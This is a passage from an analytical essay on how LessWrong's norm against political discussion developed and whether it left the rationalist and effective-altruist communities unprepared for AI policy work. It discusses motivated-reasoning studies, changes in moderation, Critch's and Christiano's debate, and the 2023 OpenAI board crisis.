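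The effect of rewards fits the present-day explanation fairly well, because people became less partisan when they were rewarded for accuracy. But participants who fill in an online survey alone still favour their own side, even though no friends are watching. That looks more like a habit than a response to immediate pressure, although people could acquire such a habit without inheriting it. The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but the experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. Yudkowsky's advice does not depend on it, since a political example would distract a student just as much if the bias were learned rather than inherited.

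### Which rules the evidence supports

The experiments bear most directly on the example rule, the advice against using political illustrations. Kahan's table is close to a test of it, since a teacher can use the skin-cream version to teach the same arithmetic as the gun-control version without giving some students a reason to stop at the wrong answer. The advice is sensible even if the effect is only a few percentage points, because it is easy to follow. Yu and Opfer's results suggest that the teacher should also draw a clearer diagram.

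The evidence for the topic rule, which keeps political subjects off a shared forum, is less direct because participants in these studies worked alone, with nobody to correct them. On a forum, other readers may point out mistakes, or an audience may make people more eager to defend their side. The 2012 LessWrong post "Is Politics the Mindkiller? An Inconclusive Test" reported a small trial on the site, which did not settle the question. If LessWrong's readers are more numerate than most people, Kahan's original result implies that they should be especially wary of political threads. The larger replication instead implies that they would make fewer mistakes than other people but lean towards their own side about as much.

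The case for the abstention rule, which tells people to stay out of lobbying and campaigns, depends partly on what they could achieve there, but these experiments measure only the damage to judgement. The participants are also ordinary citizens, who have little reason to care whether they are right. Lobbyists have more reason to be accurate, because misjudging how legislators will vote may lose them the bill, but they also spend their days among allies whose approval they want. Staying out also doesn't remove bias from the decision, since the legislators and the remaining lobbyists are subject to it too.

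Kahan and colleagues recommend keeping factual questions from becoming signs of party loyalty, rather than withdrawing from politics. They note that most never do. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. They also reject the idea that the public must hand policy decisions to experts insulated from politics. Protecting AI policy as they recommend would require persuading politicians of both parties not to make it a test of loyalty, and the abstention rule would forbid such persuasion.

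## How LessWrong limited political discussion, and how the limits loosened

LessWrong's rules cover what people post on the site, not whether they lobby or campaign elsewhere, so they are a version of the topic rule rather than the abstention rule. For the first eight years, the limit on political discussion was mostly a habit that members enforced by voting. Moderators set out detailed rules in 2017 and have since relaxed them, partly by making exceptions and partly by changing what they look for in a post.

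### The first years

Yudkowsky introduced LessWrong in a post called "About Less Wrong", which the site dates to 23 February 2009. He asked members not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, until the end of April. This was his own main subject, but he wanted the site to establish itself as a place for rationality first.

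In May, just after the restriction ended, a member pointed out in a post called "The mind-killer" that many ways of reducing the risk of human extinction lead into politics, and asked how LessWrong could discuss politics without the usual point-scoring. People on LessWrong had noticed the problem within three months of the site's opening, long before any legislature was considering a law about extinction from AI.

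Members can vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently the site displays them. One member complained that people voted down anything that looked remotely political, which went far beyond Yudkowsky's advice. In January 2021 another member reposted the essay as *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, hoping the new title would help readers remember the advice. This member thought many people had remembered only the original title, and that the site had ended up with "a vague norm about avoiding politics at all".

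A commenter on the repost suggested another reason why the slogan spread. Some newcomers wanted to argue about politics but were bad at it, and it was more polite to tell them that politics kills minds in general than to say that they lacked the skill. The commenter thought this politeness had a drawback, because members became less attentive to who could discuss politics well.

### Objections to the slogan, 2012 to 2014

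Some members thought the slogan itself stopped people thinking. The best-known statement of this complaint is the title of a 2012 post, "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer". One objection was that calling opponents "mind-killed" insults them and dismisses them without answering their arguments. Another was that the slogan favours the status quo, because if members treat every political dispute as a quarrel between two equally irrational teams, nobody can say that one team is right, and existing law stays in place. One commenter gave the example of abolitionists, who took a side and used arguments as weapons for it but were still right about slavery.

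Defenders answered that the essay warns people against accepting a bad argument because it supports the right conclusion, not against taking a side. An abolitionist, for example, could reject a bad argument against slavery without giving up the cause. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky, but it does not help someone whose comment other members voted down merely for being political.

Another member read the essay as an even stronger warning against political threads, and gave a harder case. Suppose the citizens of ancient Rome wonder whether a flight of birds means that Jupiter no longer wants heretics thrown to the lions. Someone who cares only about truth will explain that birds don't carry messages from Jupiter, but someone who wants to save the heretics will agree that eagles are a very serious omen. People in politics can thus have good reasons to support bad arguments in public. The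 essay's defender accepted this point, but feared that people who defend their allies' false claims for tactical reasons gradually come to believe them. Neither offered evidence about how often that happens. A lobbyist faces the same choice when a legislator supports an AI bill for a reason the lobbyist thinks is wrong.

The defenders also argued that political discussion would make LessWrong's membership more one-sided. A newcomer who supports the Greens might see a few political threads, decide that the site belongs to the Blues and leave. After some years, most of the remaining members would be Blues, and nobody would challenge bad ideas popular with Blues. This argument assumes only that people leave places where they feel outnumbered, not that politics damages their reasoning, so the mixed results of the experiments on motivated reasoning do not weaken it.

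In 2013 a commenter found it odd that members discussed ethics and taking over the world but expected never to reach a political controversy. The commenter said a friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that acts in humanity's interests, would probably reduce the income and status of every politician in office. Yudkowsky had also proposed that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The commenter could not see how to build this without some way of weighing different people's values against each other, and deciding how much each person's values count is a political question.

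One reply was that established political groups take years to notice a new subject, and that AI would change too fast for them to catch up. Its author expected legislatures to matter about as much to AI as the American record industry's association did when it fought Napster, the file-sharing service. That prediction now looks wrong, since by 2024 state AI bills were reaching governors' desks while the strongest systems were still under human control. The author also thought that people discuss a subject more sensibly before political camps have adopted positions on it. This was right, and LessWrong benefited from it for about ten years. But the benefit could last only until politicians took an interest, so there was also reason to prepare for when they did.

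Other participants doubted that members could tell what was political. One suggested that anarchist, libertarian and far-right ideas seemed less political on the internet because their supporters had no chance of winning an election. Another had seen the opposite in older discussion groups, where people treated progressive ideas as neutral and called any disagreement "introducing politics". In both accounts, people notice others' politics more easily than their own, so a rule against political posts mainly restricts views that are unusual in the group.

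The 2014 post "Politics is hard mode" proposed its title as a replacement for the slogan, borrowing the term for a video game's more difficult setting. The name suggests that people can get better at politics, and that beginners should practise on something easier. It is also less insulting, since it does not imply that people who fail at politics have dead minds. The replication by Stagnaro and colleagues partly supports the new name, since numerate people made fewer mistakes but were no less partisan. One sceptic thought a new name would change little, and wrote that LessWrong was already full of political discussion, including claims about race that their supporters did not regard as political.

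### The front page and the personal blogs

After LessWrong's 2017 relaunch, the moderators used the site's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* to ask members to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the front page. They argued that such issues spread quickly and can crowd out everything else, and that strong feelings make it harder for people to agree or to learn. They added that many other people are already discussing these issues, often prompted by a news story that will not matter in a few years. The moderators also discouraged any topic that the public was already discussing widely or that would be of interest for only a couple of weeks, such as a politician's recent activities. Personal blogs on the site were exempt.

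A commenter asked whether the phrase "hot-button" meant that calmer political topics were now acceptable. Another thought the phrase set the right limit, because economics and voting systems were useful topics, while a post about race, gender or Donald Trump would have to be exceptional. A moderator agreed and did not expect political discussion to increase.

In 2017 these guidelines did little to keep AI policy off the front page, because few people were discussing it, the political parties had no settled positions on it, and it was of lasting importance. Read literally, however, the guidelines would count against AI policy more as it became popular. A post about a bill that was in the news every day and due for a vote the next week would be on a crowded topic and would soon be out of date. The guidelines were therefore most restrictive about AI policy when readers could do the most to influence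 it.

LessWrong still separates its front page from personal blogs. Ruby Bloom, of the LessWrong team, explained the division in a guide in May 2019 and in an FAQ two weeks later. Members can write about almost anything. A moderator reads each new post and may promote it to the front page if the author allows this. Otherwise, it remains a personal blog post. By default, the list of latest posts on the home page shows only promoted posts, but readers can tick a box to see the rest, look at the full archive, or visit an author's page.

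Each week the moderators pick about three posts they consider especially good and email them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025. They choose only from the front page, so a political post on a personal blog normally doesn't reach those subscribers by email.

Personal posts appear in a feed of recent comments on the home page, but moderators can hide a discussion there if it becomes too heated or political. They have said they don't object to such discussions but don't want them to be the first thing a newcomer sees. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator compared the front page to the journals in which physicists publish their best work. The moderator's own Facebook page, by contrast, mixed interesting discussion with angry tribal conflict. The moderator argued that readers needed one place where they could be sure to avoid both that conflict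 and arguments about the community itself.

### From "political" to "timeless"

The moderators have not always agreed on what keeps a post off the front page. One moderator promoted a political post to the front page, and another moved it back. The second moderator explained that Habryka and Bloom now wanted to judge posts by whether they were timeless rather than whether they were political. Habryka said he had always meant this, and that the wording had become garbled as it passed from person to person. The second moderator saw the appeal of their test but thought the rule against politics was too important to give up. The site still told authors in its help text to avoid political topics.

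The timeless test requires an author to explain why a question will still matter in ten years, while the older test requires the author to direct readers' attention away from the conflict between camps. An essay on why legislatures rarely repeal emergency powers could pass both. An essay on which US party is more dangerous might pass the timeless test, because the answer could matter for decades, but it would fail the older one. A neutral summary of this week's committee hearing would pass only the older test. The change therefore allows more political argument but still excludes most political news.

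### The 2020 election notice

On 29 January 2020, LessWrong's moderators announced in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* that they might hide posts about that year's US presidential election from the home page, the comment feed and the archive. They compared election-year politics to a swarm of locusts, which a community cannot defeat but can keep out of a few places until it passes.

The moderators gave three reasons for the limits. The first was Yudkowsky's, that political examples make discussion harder. The other two were about membership. Suppose a forum's members care only about rationality. People who care 80% about rationality and 20% about politics join, and at first they talk about rationality. But if they begin to discuss politics, they attract people who care 60% about rationality and 40% about politics, and the subject of the forum gradually changes. Meanwhile, some of the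 original members leave because politics bores them or because they fear for their reputations.

The percentages illustrate the mechanism rather than measure it. When one member asked for examples of political discussion damaging the site in earlier elections, nobody produced any. Another could remember only "occasional isolated locusts". A moderator recalled that in 2016, before personal blogs existed, there had been "basically just a ban". Someone else remembered no ban and had found posts about that election in the archives, which suggested that members had followed an unwritten norm. An effective norm would have prevented such damage, so the lack of examples does not show that the danger was imaginary. It does mean that the moderators were relying on experience from other parts of the internet.

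Commenters asked for both tighter and looser limits. One wanted no politics on the site, including abstract discussions whose best examples are political. Another thought rationalists could not avoid politics forever, and already regretted not having learned more about it earlier. The second commenter wanted the moderators to make political discussion safer instead of discouraging it, and to protect the site from outsiders who might judge it by its most controversial opinions. A moderator answered that political discussion between long-standing members was good when few other people saw it, and that the notice was partly meant to let such discussion continue.

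People who worked on AI also worried about their reputations. One member wanted to discuss existential risk on LessWrong without seeming to endorse other members' political opinions. The person who replied admitted that this concern might deter many people from a more political site, but argued that the community would still need some other solution because existential risk is itself political.

### Covid and Ukraine

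The Covid pandemic tested the policy. In spring 2020, LessWrong published so much about Covid that readers complained it was hard to talk about anything else. In May the moderators largely stopped promoting posts about it. Starting in December, they made an exception for the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly updates, even though he called for the destruction of the World Health Organization and described New York's mayor as the second-worst person.

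In the comments on *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, a member asked how Mowshowitz's pandemic updates fitted the rules. Habryka replied that they clearly broke the guidelines, but that he was making an explicit exception so that readers would have basic advice at the most dangerous stage of the pandemic. Another moderator accepted that promoting Mowshowitz weakened the norm, but trusted him more than the other sources available to many readers. Mowshowitz had toned down some passages at the moderators' request. According to one moderator, he found it about ten times easier to write in his natural style, and strict enforcement might have stopped him writing at all.

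The member who had asked was not satisfied, because calmer posts about Covid were still off the front page and the exception seemed to reward strong language and favour a "gold-star club". The member proposed allowing subjects with political implications but excluding opinion pieces about American politics, and pointed out that AI safety was related to politics too. This proposal was better because it depended on how people wrote rather than what they wrote about. Other writers can't tell how to qualify for an exception made for one trusted author.

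LessWrong allowed political posts, but many readers never saw them because the home page hid personal posts by default. In the same discussion, one moderator said that even long-standing members did not realise how many posts were hidden, and some had complained about missing the Covid updates. The moderator suggested either subtracting 50 karma from personal posts instead of hiding them completely, so that one with about 75 karma would appear for everyone, or making the tick box easier to see. A reader replied that they were surprised the box existed.

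A LessWrong member published "Russia has Invaded Ukraine" on 24 February 2022, the day the full-scale invasion began, and the post drew 268 comments. The site's *Ukraine/Russia Conflict (2022)* page, which collects posts about the war, gives two reasons for covering it: the war matters for understanding the world, and it could affect the risk of nuclear war and human extinction. Both reasons apply at least as well to a law about advanced AI.

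The discussion went fairly well. Members asked why, as late as 11 February, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given only an 8% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv that year. A Ukrainian about 15 km from Kyiv described hearing explosions, and Russians explained how opinion was divided at home. Members also made mistakes, such as predicting that Ukraine's government would give up without much of a fight. But the thread was a fairly easy test, because hardly anyone in it defended the invasion and the subject didn't split LessWrong's American readers into their usual political camps.

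### The Trump administration

That harder test came with President Trump's second term, when several members published posts critical of his administration. In *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach / institution erosion / corruption?"*, a member tried to turn the argument into a research question. Critics thought Trump's expansion of executive power was unprecedented. Some supporters thought it continued an existing trend, while others agreed it was new but welcomed it. The member also acknowledged that some readers wanted to know why the site suddenly had a series of partisan posts that took the problem for granted.

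Several commenters objected. One thought that admitting to breaking a norm did not excuse breaking it. Another argued that the method would fail because people would rely on news reports or AI systems, which the commenter considered biased towards the left. A third warned that if LessWrong became partisan, half of the United States would see everything its members wanted as the enemy's agenda. The last objection is serious for anyone hoping to persuade Congress to regulate AI, since a bill usually needs votes from both parties.

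A member told Habryka that, because he ran the site, readers should not be able to tell which party he preferred. The member feared that otherwise a few Republicans would leave, Democrats would then criticise Republicans more freely, and the process would continue until partisan zealots drove out good writers. Habryka agreed that this was a danger, but he thought it would be worse if people systematically hid their opinions on important questions. He thought they should state their views openly while trying hard to be fair.

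Both sides appealed to the 2007 essay. One member cited it as a reason not to suggest that a LessWrong reader would naturally prefer one party. Another replied that Yudkowsky had objected to needless digs, not to partisan conclusions on an already political subject. The second member accepted that moderators might restrict posts about US politics, but disagreed that people who did discuss it had to pretend both parties were equally at fault. LessWrong had always treated some controversial questions as settled, including whether God exists.

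The second reading is closer to the text, but Yudkowsky asks readers not to blame a whole party, so the essay supports partisan posts less than this member suggested. The concern about Republicans leaving does not depend on the essay. It repeats the 2012 argument about membership, and it applies even if the posts are carefully reasoned.

Habryka also wrote that LessWrong had discouraged posts about US politics for many years, but that the moderators had stopped doing so four or five years earlier because politics had become more relevant to what members were trying to achieve. They still kept such posts off the front page unless the author worked hard to make them timeless and non-partisan. One member said that after nearly two decades of warnings about the mind-killer, it was "a little tricky to reverse that position".

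### How much LessWrong publishes about AI governance

In April 2025 a member asked why LessWrong did not pay much more attention to AI governance and to persuading the public. A moderator disputed the premise, estimating that about 15% of submissions to the site dealt with these subjects. The moderator said this probably made them one of the site's two most popular categories, roughly level with technical alignment research.

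The moderator then went through a sample of posts about AI and classified 34% as clearly relevant to governance and another 12% as possibly relevant. The member who had asked the question looked at the same titles and counted only 12% to 15%. The moderator had included any post that bore on policy, such as Mowshowitz's long news summaries, while the member counted only those mainly about policy. The member's figures came from four clear cases and one doubtful one, which implies a sample of little more than thirty posts. With so few, the moderator's 34% could easily be 15 points too high or too low even if everyone agreed on the definition. The moderator guessed that a similar count of all posts, not just those about AI, would give between 10% and 20%.

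Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with a ban on discussing AI policy. They do not show how many of these posts reached the front page, how good the posts were, or how much members had written before ChatGPT. They also measure writing rather than political work such as speaking to legislators.

Members who still thought the site did too little offered several explanations:

- Specialists in AI policy, such as the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, were publishing on their own newsletters and not copying their articles to LessWrong.
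- Policy professionals might avoid the site because hostile readers could use their comments there against them.
- LessWrong expects people to say what they believe even when it is tactless, and one commenter thought this practically ruled out effective political speech. Others disagreed, and argued that honesty with politicians works better than most people expect.
- Few technical people were willing to change careers, and there was little advanced training for those who were.
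- People already working on public campaigns had joined other organisations, such as PauseAI, and had less reason to post.

In the discussion of causes, only one participant put much weight on the old slogan, and even that person described the reasons as historical ones that should no longer apply. Another member thought the question was badly posed, because a community acts only when particular people decide to act. About half of LessWrong's users never write a post. The organisation behind the site had helped publish *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and some of its best-known authors regularly wrote for the public.

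### The written policy in 2026

In September 2026, LessWrong still had the FAQ that Bloom first published in 2019, with some later additions. Under it, users can post on practically any topic, but a front-page post must be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, must not be about recent events, and must be written to explain rather than persuade. The moderators "generally" keep divisive topics off the front page. They admit that they have no recent document that covers the whole site, and that they work by a kind of case law, deciding each dispute as it comes up and publishing their reasons.

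The policy can treat two posts about the same AI bill differently. An explanation of how federal preemption works could go on the front page, because it will still be useful after Congress votes. An appeal to call a senator before Thursday is about a current event and tries to persuade, so it belongs on a personal blog, where only readers who have changed their settings or follow the author are likely to see it. Members can organise a campaign on LessWrong, but the site will not normally promote it to other readers.

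## The argument that avoiding politics left the community unprepared

LessWrong's rules about front-page posts could not by themselves lose a vote in Congress. If the maxim harmed AI policy, it did so by changing what people were able or willing to do away from the site. Critics often claim this in a sentence or two, but getting from the essay to a worse outcome takes four premises:

1. Rationalists avoided politics, and the norm that grew out of Yudkowsky's essay was one of the causes.
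2. Avoiding politics left them with less political skill, or drove away people who had it.
3. These people and their institutions shaped the work on AI-safety policy.
4. That work went worse as a result.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The norm caused avoidance | People who say the essay put them off politics; less political activity than among similar people who never read it | The same avoidance before 2007, or among similar people elsewhere |
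| 2. Avoidance cost skill | Beginners' mistakes by people who had stayed away; politically able newcomers who left because of the norm | Members who do well as soon as they try |
| 3. They shaped policy work | Policy groups whose founders, staff and funders came through LessWrong | Policy groups run by people with other backgrounds |
| 4. The work suffered | Defeats that better preparation would have prevented | Defeats that a more skilled group with the same money would also have suffered |

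The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. Even if the argument fails, the community could have been unprepared for reasons that had little to do with the essay.

### Critch's case

Critch (2021) made a detailed case for the first two premises in the LessWrong post *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*. Andrew Critch was criticising a community he had helped to build. He is a mathematician who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and used to be a research fellow at MIRI, according to his LessWrong profile.

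Critch was mainly concerned with what AI researchers studied, rather than with Congress. Most alignment researchers at the time worked on how to make one AI system do what one person or group wanted. Critch wanted researchers to study what happens when many powerful systems act for many parties with different interests. He had found it much harder to persuade people around LessWrong of this than to persuade ethically minded AI researchers with no ties to the rationalists or EA. More than one LessWrong reader had told him privately that the outsiders must be reasoning badly, or that the subject must be unimportant. Critch suspected that the rationalists were the biased ones, and that their bias extended to the subject of power in general.

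Critch gave several reasons for this, most of them unrelated to the essay. Influential rationalists had deliberately avoided asking whose values a powerful AI would serve, for fear that companies and governments would start competing to control it. Critch quotes Yudkowsky, who described the early sense of common purpose as "a fragile equilibrium" that he had to defend whenever somebody asked "Friendly to who?" Critch himself had sometimes kept quiet for the same reason. He thought the policy had become pointless by 2021, since the competition had started anyway.

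Another reason was irritation. As a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, Critch often told people that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and they replied by asking who would decide how safe it should be. He came to resist such questions because they seemed to lead away from the danger. He later decided that the questions mattered, but other people who worried about AI resisted them as he had. He also thought that, while prominent researchers were dismissing the whole subject, MIRI's supporters had too rigidly defended its simple starting point of one AI with one master.

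Critch discussed the essay under a further heading, aversion to politics. He measured its influence with a version of the h-index, which academics use to rate a researcher's publications. He counted 32 LessWrong posts that cited the essay and had at least 32 karma each, which made it one of the most quoted posts on the site. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky does not tell readers to avoid thinking about politics. But the essay opens with the claim that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about it, and readers who doubt their own self-control might stay away as a precaution. They would then get less practice at thinking and talking clearly about politics, which could make them worse at it. A community with these habits would also tend to attract people who dislike political argument or find it difficult, and put off people who are good at it.

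Critch fairly labelled this part of the post "observation + speculation". His citation count shows that LessWrong's writers knew the essay, but not that they followed it. The site's list of posts that link to *Politics is the Mind-Killer* includes the 2012 attack on the slogan, with 58 karma, and the moderators' 2020 notice about election posts, with 61. Both have enough karma to count towards an index of 32, although one argues against the norm and the other enforces a version of it.

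As direct evidence about people, Critch reports that at least five intellectuals he respected in the community had told him they found it hard to think about subjects on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them. This is relevant, but many people in other professions might say the same. It also cannot show that the culture filtered out politically skilled people, because everyone he mentions had stayed. Testing that claim would require finding people with a talent for politics who looked at LessWrong and left because of how the site treated politics.

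If the community was unprepared because its members lacked practice in politics, it could train them. But if its culture had selected people who dislike politics, it would have to recruit different people.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments that Critch had combined two activities. One is thinking about how conflict works and how it affects people's ability to get things they all want. The other is deciding who should have more power and acting to bring that about. Christiano thought people who work on alignment did a great deal of the first and unusually little of the second.

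Christiano supported this with rough figures. He estimated that less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, dealt with situations involving several AI systems. In the rationalist and EA communities, he put the share of work on such questions at 10% to 20%, including research on bargaining between AIs and on designs that could reassure rival organisations. He was unsure of this second estimate, which was not based on a count, but it would have to be several times too high for the comparison to reverse. He also thought these communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment.

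Christiano said people mostly cite the essay against doing politics, not against considering how other people's politics might destroy the world. He regarded his own restraint as a choice, since he preferred work that benefits everyone, especially work that makes a future nobody wanted less likely. He also worried that, outside the community, social pressure pushes discussions of alignment toward arguments about who should be in charge. In his experience, such arguments derailed conversations about ten times as often as analysis of conflict did.

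Critch agreed that the community thought about the future better than the average AI researcher, but considered this the wrong comparison. He thought the people who will actually shape the future are highly skilled at shifting the balance of power, and that the community compared badly with them and mostly looked down on their skills.

He then explained how the aversion might spread. Many people in the community are very afraid of manipulation. When they see someone act to influence who holds power, they feel manipulated and react with fear, disgust or anger. They begin to avoid such behaviour, and then to avoid thinking about power at all, even when nobody is asking them to seek it.

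Critch thought this fear also had a benefit, because it makes people more committed to careful reasoning, which helps them understand power. In his model, fear of manipulation can therefore either increase or decrease skill, and the model does not establish which effect is larger. Critch used the first effect to explain why rationalists did better than most AI researchers, and the second to explain why they did worse than skilled political operators. That is coherent, but a model with effects in both directions could fit almost any level of skill.

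Christiano's distinction weakens the argument less for AI policy than for Critch's original subject. Lobbying and election campaigns are attempts to change what powerful people do. Christiano agrees with Critch that the alignment community traditionally avoided this kind of activity, but they disagree about whether avoiding it was a mistake.

The distinction between analysing politics and trying to shift power is also harder to maintain in practice. Suppose a Senate committee is considering a bill to require safety tests for AI models. Working out what each senator stands to gain or lose is analysis, and raising money to defeat the committee's chair is an attempt to shift power. Persuading the chair to schedule a vote falls in between, and people learn how to do it mainly by trying. A group that only analyses politics will probably misjudge, for example, which promises a senator's staff can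 keep.

One commenter under the post searched LessWrong for "confidence-building measures", the steps that rival states take to reassure each other and avoid accidental war. He found five mentions, two of them his own and two others incidental. The site's discussion of bargaining may therefore have been strong on game theory but weak on the methods diplomats use. But searching for one phrase is a crude test, since members could have discussed the same methods under another name.

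Commenters were less persuaded by Critch's claim about causes. Christiano accepted that people who dislike doing politics may also dislike discussing it, but he thought Critch had not shown that this had happened. Critch himself wrote that he was more confident that the weakness existed than in "any particular causal story" about it. Other commenters offered simpler explanations. One argued that researchers in every field study cases with few participants first because they are easier. Another said he knew power was important, but had specialised in the technical problem and left the rest to governance researchers in Oxford. This division of labour can look like aversion from outside, but it is sensible only if enough people are working on governance.

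### Accounts from people the norm affected

Critch mentions a 2019 LessWrong post whose author asked whether the maxim had itself been a mind-killer. Unlike Critch's post, it includes direct testimony of the maxim's effect. The author said Yudkowsky's essay had put him off politics for years, and that part of him wished he had never read it. He had misread Yudkowsky's exception for discussions among people who are already rational, and thought it meant that people could discuss politics rationally only with rational people. Since nobody is perfectly rational, he saw no point in trying.

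He blamed himself rather than Yudkowsky. In the comments he added that he had, or would soon have, some influence over policy in one or more areas, and that without the essay he would probably have reached this position earlier or taken it more seriously. His account supports the claim that the norm kept at least one capable person out of politics, but it also suggests that the effect can wear off. One commenter doubted that many others had read the essay this way, and another thought most of the people he saw discussing politics would reason better if they discussed it less.

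The argument also depends on the norm having spread beyond LessWrong, because many people in AI policy entered the field through effective altruism (EA). In August 2025 a post on the EA Forum described politics as a blind spot in the movement. Its author had often heard the maxim in EA circles, sometimes as a joke, and thought it had discouraged people from engaging with politics. The post also gives other causes: effective altruists look for problems that few people are working on, many dislike the hostility of party politics, and charities risk legal trouble if they become partisan. The author still wanted most members to remain nonpartisan, but thought they underestimated how much this limited their understanding of the US government.

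The example given for this argument was the Trump administration's 2025 cuts to foreign aid, which surprised most effective altruists. One participant in the discussion had predicted significant cuts around September 2024, after an hour or two of research, and had estimated that a victory for Kamala Harris would mean about $16 billion more in aid over a presidential term. If so little research was enough, the movement had missed the danger through inattention rather than lack of ability. But preventing the cuts would have been much harder than foreseeing them. Other participants pointed out that the movement's largest funder had been among the ten biggest donors in the 2024 US elections, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement avoided politics.

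*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) began as a talk that Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave at an EA conference in Boston in 2024. He explained the need for political thinking by dividing the history of EA and AI safety into three periods, and did not blame the essay. Until about 2013, people mainly needed to think independently and question assumptions. Then they founded organisations, which required them to carry out plans and keep firm rules against lying and manipulation. From about the time of ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, their actions began to affect national politics. Ngo argued that at this scale they needed to adapt to other people's reactions, earn trust through good character, and understand the social forces behind political change.

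Ngo also thought failure would do more harm than before, because a movement that obtains a bad law can harm a whole country, whereas a failed start-up loses its investors' money. His example was environmentalism, which he accused of making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. His point about skills gives a rival explanation for the community's weakness. People who are good at developing unfashionable ideas may be bad at building coalitions, whatever they have read about politics, and a group that succeeded at developing such ideas would have recruited people for that skill.

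The responses to the talk show what lack of practice can look like. Ngo put the faster growth of the US economy down mainly to lighter regulation than in Europe. On his own graph, the US economy had grown by 55% since 2000 and the EU's by 35%. A commenter pointed out that the US population had grown by about 20% over the period and the EU's by about 5%. With the EU's population growth, the US economy would have grown by

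1.55 / 1.20 × 1.05 − 1 ≈ 36%

which is almost exactly the European figure. Ngo had also said that Elon Musk wanted AI to decentralise control over information. LessWrong's Habryka offered an even bet that within a year Musk would clearly endorse censorship of criticism of himself or the Trump administration. Ngo then agreed that he should have distinguished a group's platform from what its members really want.

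Ngo had warned his audience that he was going far outside his expertise, and his two mistakes seem to come from inexperience rather than partisanship. Readers corrected both because he had published the talk where people could object to it. That is a reason to discuss politics on such forums, since someone who makes the same mistakes in a private briefing may never find out.

A 2026 post gave the most optimistic version of the claim. Its author, who runs a think tank that briefs European and international officials, described much of the reluctance to do this work as learned helplessness and an "ugh-field", rationalist slang for a subject people avoid because it feels unpleasant. The author said people can learn to overcome it, and that technical people who move into advocacy often do very well, especially alongside colleagues who know how institutions operate. The author has an interest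 in recruiting such people, and told readers to discount the post accordingly.

If this is right, the aversion is real but Critch's filter is weak, because the culture did not select people who are incapable of politics. However, the technical people who switch to policy work are volunteers, so their success is weak evidence that colleagues who would hate the work could do it. Training also takes time, and someone who starts learning in 2026 how legislatures work may become good at it but could not have helped with the bills of 2024.

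### The OpenAI board

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and within five days agreed to take him back. Critics can point to this as a case in which people who worried about AI had power and did not know how to use it. The directors had every right to remove Altman but could not make the decision last. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and its directors had a legal duty to put the organisation's mission before investors' profits.

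Four directors voted to dismiss him. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Helen Toner worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had served on the board of an EA charity. Toner and McCauley therefore had close ties to EA, but none of the four was known mainly as a member of LessWrong.

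In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The announcement gave few details, but more came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the board removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, not for any single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for the board in 2023 accusing Altman of lying consistently and setting executives against one another. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he had spent months gathering evidence.

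Despite these months of work, the directors had not secured the support they needed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati had her own complaints about Altman but wanted him to stay, and pressed the board for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart. Most of the staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return, including Sutskever, who later said he had signed to save the company. The chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for a board under Altman and had vetoed at least two, although he called their input suggestions, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The same article reports Sutskever's view that the board had acted hastily, lacked experience and accepted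 poor legal advice.

In a deposition, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would go against its mission. By his account, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of the directors' duties, since a charity meant to benefit humanity should close if it is doing harm. But employees who feared for their jobs were unlikely to support a board that took this view. A politically skilled director would have asked beforehand what Murati, the staff and Microsoft would do, and prepared a public explanation.

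The episode supports a limited version of the second premise. Some people close to EA made serious political mistakes, and one of their allies blamed inexperience. Sutskever and Murati both had reasons to present their own part favourably, but their accounts agree that the board failed to prepare the people it depended on. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case concerned OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

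The directors' dispute is much weaker evidence that a norm against politics damaged AI policy. Toner was a policy specialist at a university in Washington, so she had hardly stayed away from government. The directors also tried to take power from one of the most influential people in the industry, which Christiano says the alignment community rarely does. Their stated reasons were about honesty and oversight rather than the risk of extinction, and knowledge of Congress would not have helped much in a dispute inside a company.

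Better preparation might not have saved the decision either, because the board controlled Altman's job but could not stop staff from leaving for Microsoft. A board of experienced business people would probably have handled the announcement better, and might have seen in advance that it could not win. The case would be strong evidence for the fourth premise only if the directors had neglected to prepare because they thought politics was beneath them or bad for their judgement, but their haste and inexperience are enough to explain what happened.

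### The same people without the essay

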